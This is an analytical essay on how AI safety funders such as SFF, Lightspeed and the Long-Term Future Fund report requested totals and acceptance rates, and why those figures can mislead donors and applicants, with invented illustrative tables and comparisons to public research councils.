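Habryka thought he had found $15–20 million of grants that met the bar he had used in earlier rounds at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and guessed that with more time he could have found another $5–10 million. By his estimate, good projects needed $20–30 million, or 13–20% of the default requests. Lightspeed's awards covered between a third and a half of that, compared with 6.4% of everything requested. This is one evaluator's quick judgment, but it is much closer to a measure of unmet need than the $150 million in default requests.

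The FTX Future Fund did not publish the total amount requested in its 2022 open call, but it reported that some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A single request for $100 million would have been almost four times what the whole call gave out. The fund had encouraged applicants to think of projects that could grow enormously, though it wanted those projects to start small and expand once they showed signs of working. The wording of a call can evidently add a great deal to the total requested.

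SFF has never published a requested total either, although its application form asks for one or more budget figures.

### How a few requests can dominate the total

Suppose a fund with $10 million receives 100 requests, 95 for $200,000 each ($19 million in total) and five for $5 million each ($25 million in total). The table shows the fund's figures if it pays for 50 of the small projects in full, if it does the same but the five large applicants had not applied, and if it pays for two of the large projects instead.

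| Case | Requested | Granted | Acceptance rate | Funded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds 50 small projects | $44m | $10m | 50% | 23% |
| Funds 50 small projects, no large requests received | $19m | $10m | 53% | 53% |
| Funds two large projects | $44m | $10m | 2% | 23% |

Five of the 100 applicants account for 57% of the money requested. Excluding them hardly changes the acceptance rate but more than doubles the funded share, even though the fund made the same grants. A donor who saw only the 23% funded share might conclude that the fund rejected most applicants.

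The funded share is the same in the first and third rows, but an applicant asking for $200,000 has a better than even chance in one and no chance in the other. Publishing the median request would help, since it is $200,000 with or without the large applicants. Publishing acceptance rates by size of request would help more.

The distribution in the invented round is exaggerated but not absurd. Habryka described Lightspeed's requests as somewhat heavy-tailed, meaning that a minority of large requests made up a disproportionate share of the total, though not an extreme one. Lightspeed Grants had invited requests of up to $5 million, which presumably limited the effect. Grants can be just as lopsided as requests. In the Future Fund's open call, 14 of the 69 grants were for $500,000 or more, and they accounted for about $15 million of the $27 million granted.

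### Why applicants ask for more

The amount an applicant requests is partly strategic. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz warned that SFF's S-Process rewarded applicants for asking for a lot of money, and advised them to do so if they could make a credible case for spending it.

The reason lay in how Recommenders entered their opinions. For each applicant they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the value curved in between. Unless a Recommender changed the curve, the software assumed that value fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If a Recommender keeps giving until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, the result is:

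Grant = most the applicant could use × (1 − value of a dollar elsewhere ÷ value of the applicant's first dollar)

The grant is proportional to the amount the applicant can claim to use. If the first dollar is worth 1.0 and a dollar elsewhere is worth 0.5, the default curve gives these results:

| Most the applicant could use | Value of the 100,000th dollar | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
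| $200,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.8 | $250,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.9 | $500,000 |

An applicant who needs exactly $100,000 and says so gets half of it. To get the full amount, they have to persuade the Recommender that $200,000 would be useful. The formula can also give more money to a worse project. A project whose first dollar is worth only 0.6, but which could supposedly use $2 million, would get about $333,000, over three times as much as an excellent project that could use $200,000.

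Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz thought they came nowhere near correcting for the problem. People also tend to anchor on the number they are shown, and a Recommender had to enter some maximum.

The amount of money available made the problem worse. By his account, any one Recommender given the whole budget in 2021 would have returned a substantial part of it, because there were too few good places to give. An extra dollar was therefore worth little elsewhere, which in the formula moves the grant towards the full amount the applicant could use. An acceptable project with a big budget had little to lose by requesting all of it.

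By 2024 good applications were plentiful, and many applicants had apparently taken Mowshowitz's advice to ask for more money. He saw many requests far larger than anything the applicant had ever spent. Several good organisations asked for more than an individual Recommender's whole budget, and some asked for a large part of the entire round. He did not regret publishing the advice, but he had to adjust for its effects.

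SFF had meanwhile begun letting Recommenders describe an applicant's value in several straight segments instead of one curve. A Recommender could now give the first $100,000 a very high value and anything beyond it little or none. Under the old method, requesting $500,000 almost automatically made the first $100,000 easier to get, because the 100,000th dollar was valued at 0.8 instead of the zero it would have received with a smaller request. With segments, the size of the request need not affect the value of the early dollars.

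The new method lets a Recommender ignore an inflated request but doesn't require it. Mowshowitz went through his ratings separately to check whether each request was reasonable for the organisation making it, and tried to reward modest requests. He considered whether applicants wanted all or only part of their budget from SFF, how many months the money would last, and whether they planned to grow faster than is usually wise.

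He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on the margin in 2024, though by less than before, and he knew of at least one Recommender with whom it backfired. Because the incentive to ask for more has weakened, requests from SFF applicants in 2021 and 2024 would not be comparable even if SFF published both totals.

Those adjustments also show that a total of requested amounts would combine requests that aren't directly comparable. It would count one-year and three-year budgets at face value, though a three-year budget may be for a smaller project. It would also treat requests for all of an organisation's costs the same way as requests for the last tenth of them.

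### Asking for too little, or asking twice

Some applicants ask for less than they could use. The clearest evidence comes from Lightspeed, whose applicants gave maximums totaling $350 million, about $200 million more than their default requests. The maximums may be optimistic, but a funder that asked only for the default figure would not have learned about the difference.

Mowshowitz worries that non-profit budgets are too low more often than too high, particularly in AI, where staff could earn far more at a company. Other Recommenders in 2024 paid a lot of attention to whether salaries were excessive. Applicants who expect that scrutiny have a reason to propose lean budgets, so the total requested may be less than the projects could use.

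Totals of requested amounts leave out the needs of people who never apply. Mowshowitz's example is Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was living extremely cheaply and losing a good deal of productivity as a result. Many people learned this only from a podcast interview, and support seems to have followed quickly. Before the interview, a tally of grant requests might not have shown this need.

Adding up requests to different funders can understate how much of the need was met. If a researcher needs $300,000 and asks three funders for the full amount, the combined requests total $900,000. If one funder grants the $300,000, the combined funded share is 33%, even though the project is fully funded.

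The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed overlapped in this way in 2023. According to SFF's list, 13 of the 95 projects with a Lightspeed award also had a recommendation or a Speculation Grant from SFF's own process. FAR AI, for instance, got about $473,000 through Lightspeed and $404,000 through SFF. The list covers only successful projects, so the overlap among rejected ones is unknown.

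The FTX Future Fund said that if it ran another open call, it would consider asking applicants more about their existing funding and about applications pending elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) call requires anyone who submits to more than one of SFF's 2026 rounds to have a separate team, plan and budget for each application. This prevents some double counting within SFF's process, but it doesn't stop applicants from submitting the same budget to another funder.

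Even an applicant that makes a single request for money it really needs may be able to get that money from another funder. In 2024, Mowshowitz gave less weight to large grants for METR, which evaluates the most advanced AI models, because its work was widely respected and it could raise money from donors who don't usually fund work on catastrophic risk. He preferred to save his budget for organisations that other funders would find harder to understand. If METR had asked SFF for $5 million and received $500,000, other funders might still have provided the remaining $4.5 million.

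### Where SFF's next dollars would go

SFF has published a different measure of demand after two of its rounds. For each, SFF reran the allocation using the Recommenders' final value curves and a larger hypothetical budget, then listed who would get the extra money.

After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated distributing an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. It divided the first $5 million among Recommenders using the curves that Jaan Tallinn had already drawn for them. Those curves did not cover more than that, so it divided the other $10 million among them in proportion to Tallinn's existing valuations. Each Recommender's own curves then determined which applicants got the money.

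SFF published a result only if the extra amount was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's base request. An organisation that had asked for $1 million and would have got another $60,000 is therefore missing, while one that had asked for $400,000 would appear. The 2025 list has 55 entries. These are some of the largest, by the charity that would receive the money:

| Receiving charity | With an extra $5m | With an extra $15m |
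|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| FAR AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| All 55 entries | $4.85m | $14.22m |

SecureBio would get most of its extra money from the first $5 million, while METR would get most of its from the next $10 million. Together, the Recommenders would therefore have funded more of SecureBio's work before turning to METR's. This order also depends on which Recommenders would control the extra money, so it isn't a clear ranking of the two organizations.

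The entries add up to 97% of the extra $5 million and 95% of the extra $15 million. The threshold and rounding presumably account for the rest.

The earlier list is less complete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) used the same threshold but simulated an extra $5 million and $10 million, dividing both sums among Recommenders in proportion. Its 54 entries total only $2.9 million and $8.1 million, respectively. In the $5 million column, 29 of the 54 are zero, and some of those were probably amounts too small to publish. The increase between the two years' totals comes partly from how much SFF left out.

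The threshold also shows the maximum size of some requests. Any 2025 entry below $100,000 in both scenarios must have qualified by being at least 10% of the base request. For example, an entry of $10,000 to be paid through the research group Convergence Analysis implies a base request of no more than about $100,000. Eleven of the 55 entries give an upper limit in this way, but the other requests could be almost any size.

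These lists are much more informative to a donor than a requested total. An applicant appears on them only if a Recommender thinks the next dollar would do some good, regardless of how much the applicant requested. The simulation also starts from what SFF was already giving, so an organisation that the round had funded generously has to justify receiving more. The lists name recipients and amounts, so a donor can act on them directly.

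SFF chose the $15 million before running the simulation, and the software keeps allocating money until it runs out or Recommenders see no more value in giving. The entries add up to roughly $15 million for that reason, so the $14.22 million total doesn't measure the field's funding gap. A simulation with $30 million might have filled a longer list, or it might have run out of worthwhile projects at $18 million.

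Together with the $34.92 million that SFF planned to give in 2025, the results suggest that Recommenders saw some value in at least about $49 million of grants. How much value is unclear, because SFF did not publish the value of the last dollar. If the last extra grants were nearly as good as those in the real round, other donors should be keen to fund them, but if they were a tenth as good, most donors could do better elsewhere. The published amounts could be the same in both cases. Habryka's estimate for Lightspeed is rougher, but it refers to a stated standard, which a donor would need to judge how much good work is unfunded.

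The lists also cover only projects that reached the Recommenders, so they leave out applicants who got no further and useful work that nobody has proposed.

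## Why acceptance rates rise, fall and differ

Dividing the money a fund grants by its average grant gives the number of grants. Dividing that number by the applications it received gives its acceptance rate:

Acceptance rate = money granted ÷ (average grant × applications)

The amount in brackets is the cost of giving every applicant an average-sized grant, and the acceptance rate is the share of that cost the fund covered. The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any fund, provided all three figures cover the same decisions. It doesn't include the funding bar, so a falling rate doesn't show that a fund has become stricter.

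In this invented example, a fund spends $1.2 million every year:

| Year | Applications | Grants | Average grant | Acceptance rate | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 30 | $40,000 | 30% | – |
| 100 hopeless applications are added | 200 | 30 | $40,000 | 15% | Same |
| The 30 successful applicants apply in pairs | 85 | 15 | $80,000 | 18% | Same |
| 20 strong applicants replace 20 weak ones | 100 | 30 | $40,000 | 30% | Higher |

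The fund pays for exactly the same work in the first three rows, yet its acceptance rate is 30%, 15% and 18%. In the last row, 50 projects would have cleared the starting year's bar, but the fund can afford only 30. Its acceptance rate doesn't change, even though it rejects 20 projects it would have funded before.

Larger grants raise the bar for funding unless they pay for more work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to start paying for multi-year grants all at once, which left less money for other applicants. According to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, the number of researchers winning R01 grants, the NIH's standard research project award, fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. The acceptance rate for established investigators fell from 27% to 20%. Some of the rejected projects would presumably have won a grant a year earlier, so the NIH's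 bar rose.

### The Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2023

The acceptance rate at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) nearly doubled between 2020 and the year to March 2023, although applications quadrupled:

| | 2020 | March 2022–March 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 | × 4.2 |
| Money granted | about $1.3m | about $9.1m | × 7.0 |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 | × 0.9 |
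| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% | × 1.9 |

LTFF's acceptance rate rose because its funding grew faster than applications and its average grant shrank slightly. If its funding had stayed at $1.3 million, it could have made about 38 grants of the later size, and only 4% of applicants would have succeeded.

LTFF's figures after 2020 could reflect either a lower bar or better applicants. The managers tried to fund whatever cleared the bar, so spending rose partly because more projects cleared it. In 2022 one manager wrote that a lack of great applications limited the fund more than a lack of money did. Bergal thought that accepting applications on a rolling basis and no longer requiring a public report on every grant had also brought in good opportunities the fund would otherwise have missed.

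LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year, assuming the managers' ratings were consistent. The 30% rate therefore combines decisions made under both bars. Nobody has published a similar comparison between 2020 and 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether LTFF was stricter or more lenient in early 2022 than in 2020.

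### Budget and bar

From 2023 on, money did limit the fund. LTFF spent about $1 million a month that spring and had just under $1 million in reserve on 3 July. The formula shows what happened to its rate, here counting only grants that it paid:

| | January 2022–April 2023 | May 2023–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a month | about 74 | 75 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
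| Money paid a month | about $760,000 | about $488,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 27% | 17% |

Applications and the average grant barely changed, so the acceptance rate fell almost entirely because spending fell. The managers cut spending by raising the bar for funding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund raised it several more times in 2023, up to a peak around September. Donors then gave more, partly because Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for each dollar from others, and by spring 2024 the bar was back to roughly its early 2023 level.

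Bergal's estimate fits this account fairly well. If the first increase in the bar removed 28% of successful applicants, an acceptance rate of 27% would fall to about 20%. The actual rate was 17%, as one would expect if the bar was higher still for part of the period.

In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the fund's managers used fictional examples of grants they would make at different levels of fundraising to show donors how the bar for a grant depends on the money available. They assumed that applications would keep arriving at about the same rate and quality.

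Open Philanthropy also raised its bar after FTX collapsed in November 2022, although its staff expected its total spending to stay flat or grow. Other funders had less money and more people were seeking funding, so Open Philanthropy had more good projects to choose from. Its staff estimated that about 55% (range 40–70%) of its grantmaking in this area over the previous 18 months would have met the new bar.

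Acceptance rates are also a poor guide to which fund has the higher bar. The FTX Future Fund accepted 4% of applications to its 2022 open call, and LTFF accepted 22% in 2023. An LTFF manager who gave both figures thought the Future Fund's bar was, if anything, substantially lower than LTFF's.

A funder that fixes both its budget and the size of its grants limits the number of awards before anyone applies. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round that the platform grantmaking.ai ran in 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. If it spent exactly $1 million, the round could fund between 20 and 200 projects. With 500 applications, the acceptance rate would be between 4% and 40%, depending only on the size of the grants.

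A fund that is closing can face pressure to lower its bar for grants, because it has to spend what it has left. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers said their plan for the remaining money meant they didn't have to lower the bar significantly.

### Out-of-scope and spam applications

EA Funds has published rates for LTFF and two of its other funds in the same format. Linchuan Zhang, who posts on the EA Forum as Linch, reported on the fund for projects that support the effective altruism community (Linch (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*). A separate report by Linch covers the Animal Welfare Fund. The last two columns rank the funds in almost opposite orders:

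| Fund and period | Applications | Approved | Share desk-rejected | Rate, all applications | Rate without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023–March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 18.5% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, June 2023–March 2024 | 266 | 49 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 28.3% |
| Animal Welfare Fund, May 2022–March 2024 | 685 | 111 | 40.3% | 16.2% | 27.1% |

LTFF has the highest acceptance rate of the three funds when desk rejections are included, but the lowest when they are excluded. The Animal Welfare Fund may have attracted so many unsuitable applications because people can easily name an animal charity and apply for funding for it, but the reports do not describe those applications.

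LTFF's managers partly blamed spam for the drop in their acceptance rate in 2023, but their figures give this little support. The share of applications they desk-rejected fell from about 25% to 18.5%, while the acceptance rate excluding desk rejections fell from 50.0% to 23.7%. Desk-rejected spam can't have caused the fall in the second rate, so spam could have contributed only if more of it looked plausible enough to get a full review.

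### Publicity and the cost of applying

Advertising a call brings in more applicants, but their applications may be worse on average. One LTFF manager, describing a round in which the share of good applications had fallen, warned against indiscriminate outreach because it created work for reviewers. He preferred publishing project ideas and approaching people in particular fields. This targeted outreach could raise the acceptance rate, whereas the FTX Future Fund's Twitter campaign probably lowered its rate.

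Publishing an acceptance rate is also publicity. When LTFF's manager gave the 2023 figures, a reader who was thinking of applying replied that they would have guessed a rate ten times lower. If many people had similarly underestimated the rate, the published figure should bring in more applications and so reduce the next acceptance rate.

Making applications easier has a similar effect, as with Open Philanthropy's 300-word expressions of interest. Lightcone Commons has only four required sections, accepts applications all year and has dropped the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) requirement for an early grant. Its founder wrote about soliciting thousands of applications and expected funders to give $15–25 million in the first round. If the platform distributed $20 million at the $101,000 average award of his earlier Lightspeed round, it could fund about 200 projects, which is 20% of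 1,000 applications or 7% of 3,000. The lower rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the evaluators were stricter.

When one funder collapses, applicants also turn to others. According to Bergal, LTFF received more applications after FTX failed, just as it had less money to give.

### Screening before submission

Some applications fail before a funder sees them. The University of Southern California's notice to faculty, *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, listed SFF's 2025 round as limited to one application per institution. Faculty who wanted to apply had to send a two-page summary and a CV to an internal competition, which closed five weeks before SFF's deadline.

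Suppose ten universities each have five researchers with a proposal, and one proposal at each is good enough to fund. If all 50 researchers apply, the funder accepts 20%. If each university correctly identifies its best proposal and submits only that one, the funder receives ten applications and accepts 100%. It makes the same ten grants in both cases, but in the second it never receives the 40 proposals it would have rejected.

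It is unclear how widely the limit applied. SFF's 2025 list includes two organisations with two projects each, so the limit may have covered only some institutions or parts of the round, or the university may have misread it. The notice also doesn't include the number of people who competed internally.

### Applications written with AI

No AI safety funder appears to have published evidence that AI-written applications increased the number of applications it received. Lightcone Commons gives each application a score from Pangram, software that detects AI-written text, but has published no totals. More proposals reached SFF's Recommenders in 2026 than in 2025, but SFF had also doubled the money it advertised.

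The evidence from research funders is better but does not establish the cause. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, thought a link with AI was likely but wrote that they could not yet pinpoint it. Wilsdon said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that early data for 2026 suggested even faster growth.

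Acceptance rates can change for more than one reason at once, as with the European Research Council's (ERC) Starting Grants for early-career researchers. The council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 call, up 60% from 4,807. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that the council's planned budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million, which would fund about 373 grants instead of 421. Together, these changes would lower the acceptance rate from 8.8% to 4.8%. The rate would still fall to 5.5% if the council funded 421 grants, so the growth in applications accounts for most of the drop.

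But the ERC had also changed who could apply. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*, notes that researchers used to be eligible from two to seven years after their doctorate, and can now apply at any time in the first ten years. The window has doubled from five years to ten, which might explain the 60% rise even if AI had no effect.

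Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu and former ERC evaluator, blames AI for much of the increase in applications. She found many of the extra applications dull and unoriginal, and argued that a well-written application with a good idea has about the same chance as before. Rees and Wilsdon instead fear that reviewers will face so many good-looking proposals that their choices become largely arbitrary. In their data, the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. AI would lower the average acceptance rate under either view, but the best applicants' odds would fall only if Rees and Wilsdon are right.

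AI might also affect which applications succeed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses proposals that researchers at two large American universities sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). At the NIH, proposals that used language models more heavily had a success rate about four percentage points higher, even when compared with other proposals by the same researcher. There was no significant difference at the NSF. The NIH result is only a correlation, and the study does not measure whether researchers submitted more proposals.

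### Comparison with research councils

Public research funders report their counts more regularly than AI safety funders do. The Austrian Science Fund (2026) decided on 407 applications at one board meeting and approved 108, worth €45.6 million. Iceland's main public fund for new technology, the Technology Development Fund (2026), offered 49 projects grants totalling ISK 803 million in its spring round.

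| Funder | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Science Fund, one 2026 meeting | 407 | 108 | 27% |
| Technology Development Fund, spring 2026 | 373 | 49 | 13% |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2026 call | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2027 call (projected) | 7,710 | about 373 | 4.8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023–March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project, 2025 | over 800 | 60 | at most 7.5% |

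The AI safety funders' acceptance rates fall within the range of the councils' rates, but the applicants and awards differ too much for the comparison to show much more than that. The average Austrian grant was about €422,000, more than ten times LTFF's average in dollars, and the Austrian fund based its decisions on international peer review. ERC applicants need a doctorate, and the council restricts how soon people with low scores can reapply, whereas LTFF would consider a short application from almost anyone. Iceland's fund supports product development and marketing as well as applied research.

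The rates also have different denominators. The Austrian figure covers only applications that were ready for a decision, so it leaves out any still under review and possibly some that failed an earlier check. The Alignment Project's figure covers every expression of interest. Acceptance rates can vary even between one funder's programmes. In the same round, the Austrian fund accepted 29% of applications (22 of 77) to ESPRIT, its career programme.

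### What a rate implies for one applicant

A fund's average combines people with very different chances. Consider another invented fund with an acceptance rate of 20%:

| Applicants | Number | Chance of a grant | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| In scope but weak | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| Strong | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| All | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The 20% average acceptance rate in this round doesn't match any applicant's chances. A strong applicant who relies on the average will underestimate their chances by a factor of three, and a weak one will overestimate theirs by a factor of five. If 100 more out-of-scope people apply, the average falls to 10%, but everybody else's chances stay the same.

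Real funds probably have a spread of this kind, as the FTX Future Fund's success rates by reviewer score suggest. Applicants didn't know their scores when they applied, and many would have misjudged them.

The average is just as misleading for somebody applying to several funds, because a weakness in a project that puts off one funder will often put off the next. If five funds each accepted 20% of applicants at random, an applicant would have a 67% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.8⁵). If the table's odds apply at each fund instead, the chance is 99% for a strong applicant, about 18% for a weak one, and 39% on average across all 100 applicants, including the 20 who are out of scope everywhere. That average would be lower still if the funds share evaluators, as LTFF and Lightcone Commons do.

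An application's chances also depend on its subject and timing. During 2023 and early 2024, LTFF set a mildly higher bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because other funders had begun to support it. An application in September 2023 faced a higher bar than the same application would have six months later.

Personal connections may matter as well. One former LTFF manager reported becoming sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles. In such a system, newcomers would have below-average odds even if their work were equally good.

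Applicants can learn more from examples of borderline projects than from an acceptance rate. *The grant decision boundary* describes fictionalised LTFF applications at or just below the funding threshold. Applicants can compare their own plans with these examples, although one reader complained that the post didn't indicate which projects had passed.

### Rejections and the projects nobody funded

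LTFF did not approve 666 of the 825 applications in its last reported period. This figure overstates the number of good projects that lacked money, because 153 were desk rejections and the managers thought many of the others too weak. Some applicants had found money elsewhere, and some withdrew.

If the higher bar excluded Bergal's 28% of the projects that would have cleared the early 2022 bar, the 159 approvals are the remaining 72%, and about 62 projects missed out. At the average approved grant of about $40,000, those projects would have cost roughly $2.5 million. This rough estimate assumes that the mix of applications stayed the same, and it's probably too low, since the bar was even higher for part of the period. Still, 62 is less than a tenth of the number of applications that LTFF turned down or lost.

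Funders also reject good projects for reasons other than money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs for projects of all kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications (6.4%). Alexander told the other 612 that many had great ideas he couldn't fund, whether because the evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth, because the evaluators had conflicts of interest, or because there wasn't enough money. Others didn't suit his approach to grantmaking. He didn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of good projects among the 612 is unknown.

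Resubmission can inflate rejection counts further. If three funds reject a researcher's plan and a fourth funds an improved version, the count rises by three even though the project was funded. Some projects that LTFF rejected may have qualified soon afterward. When its bar fell in 2024, Zhang and colleagues told donors that projects just below the old bar would now narrowly pass.

Rejection counts can also understate how many projects lack funding. In 2023, LTFF put about 40% of its above-bar grants on hold because it lacked money, and these were not rejections. No count includes people who never apply. EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to start an organisation depends partly on how hard it is to get early money, because most have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. It thinks a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens.

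A lack of privacy can also deter applicants, as LTFF's old rule on public reports may have done. The grantmaking.ai round made most application text public, though applicants could keep sensitive details private. Outsiders may be able to count the applications to that round, but not the people who didn't apply because they preferred not to publish their plans.
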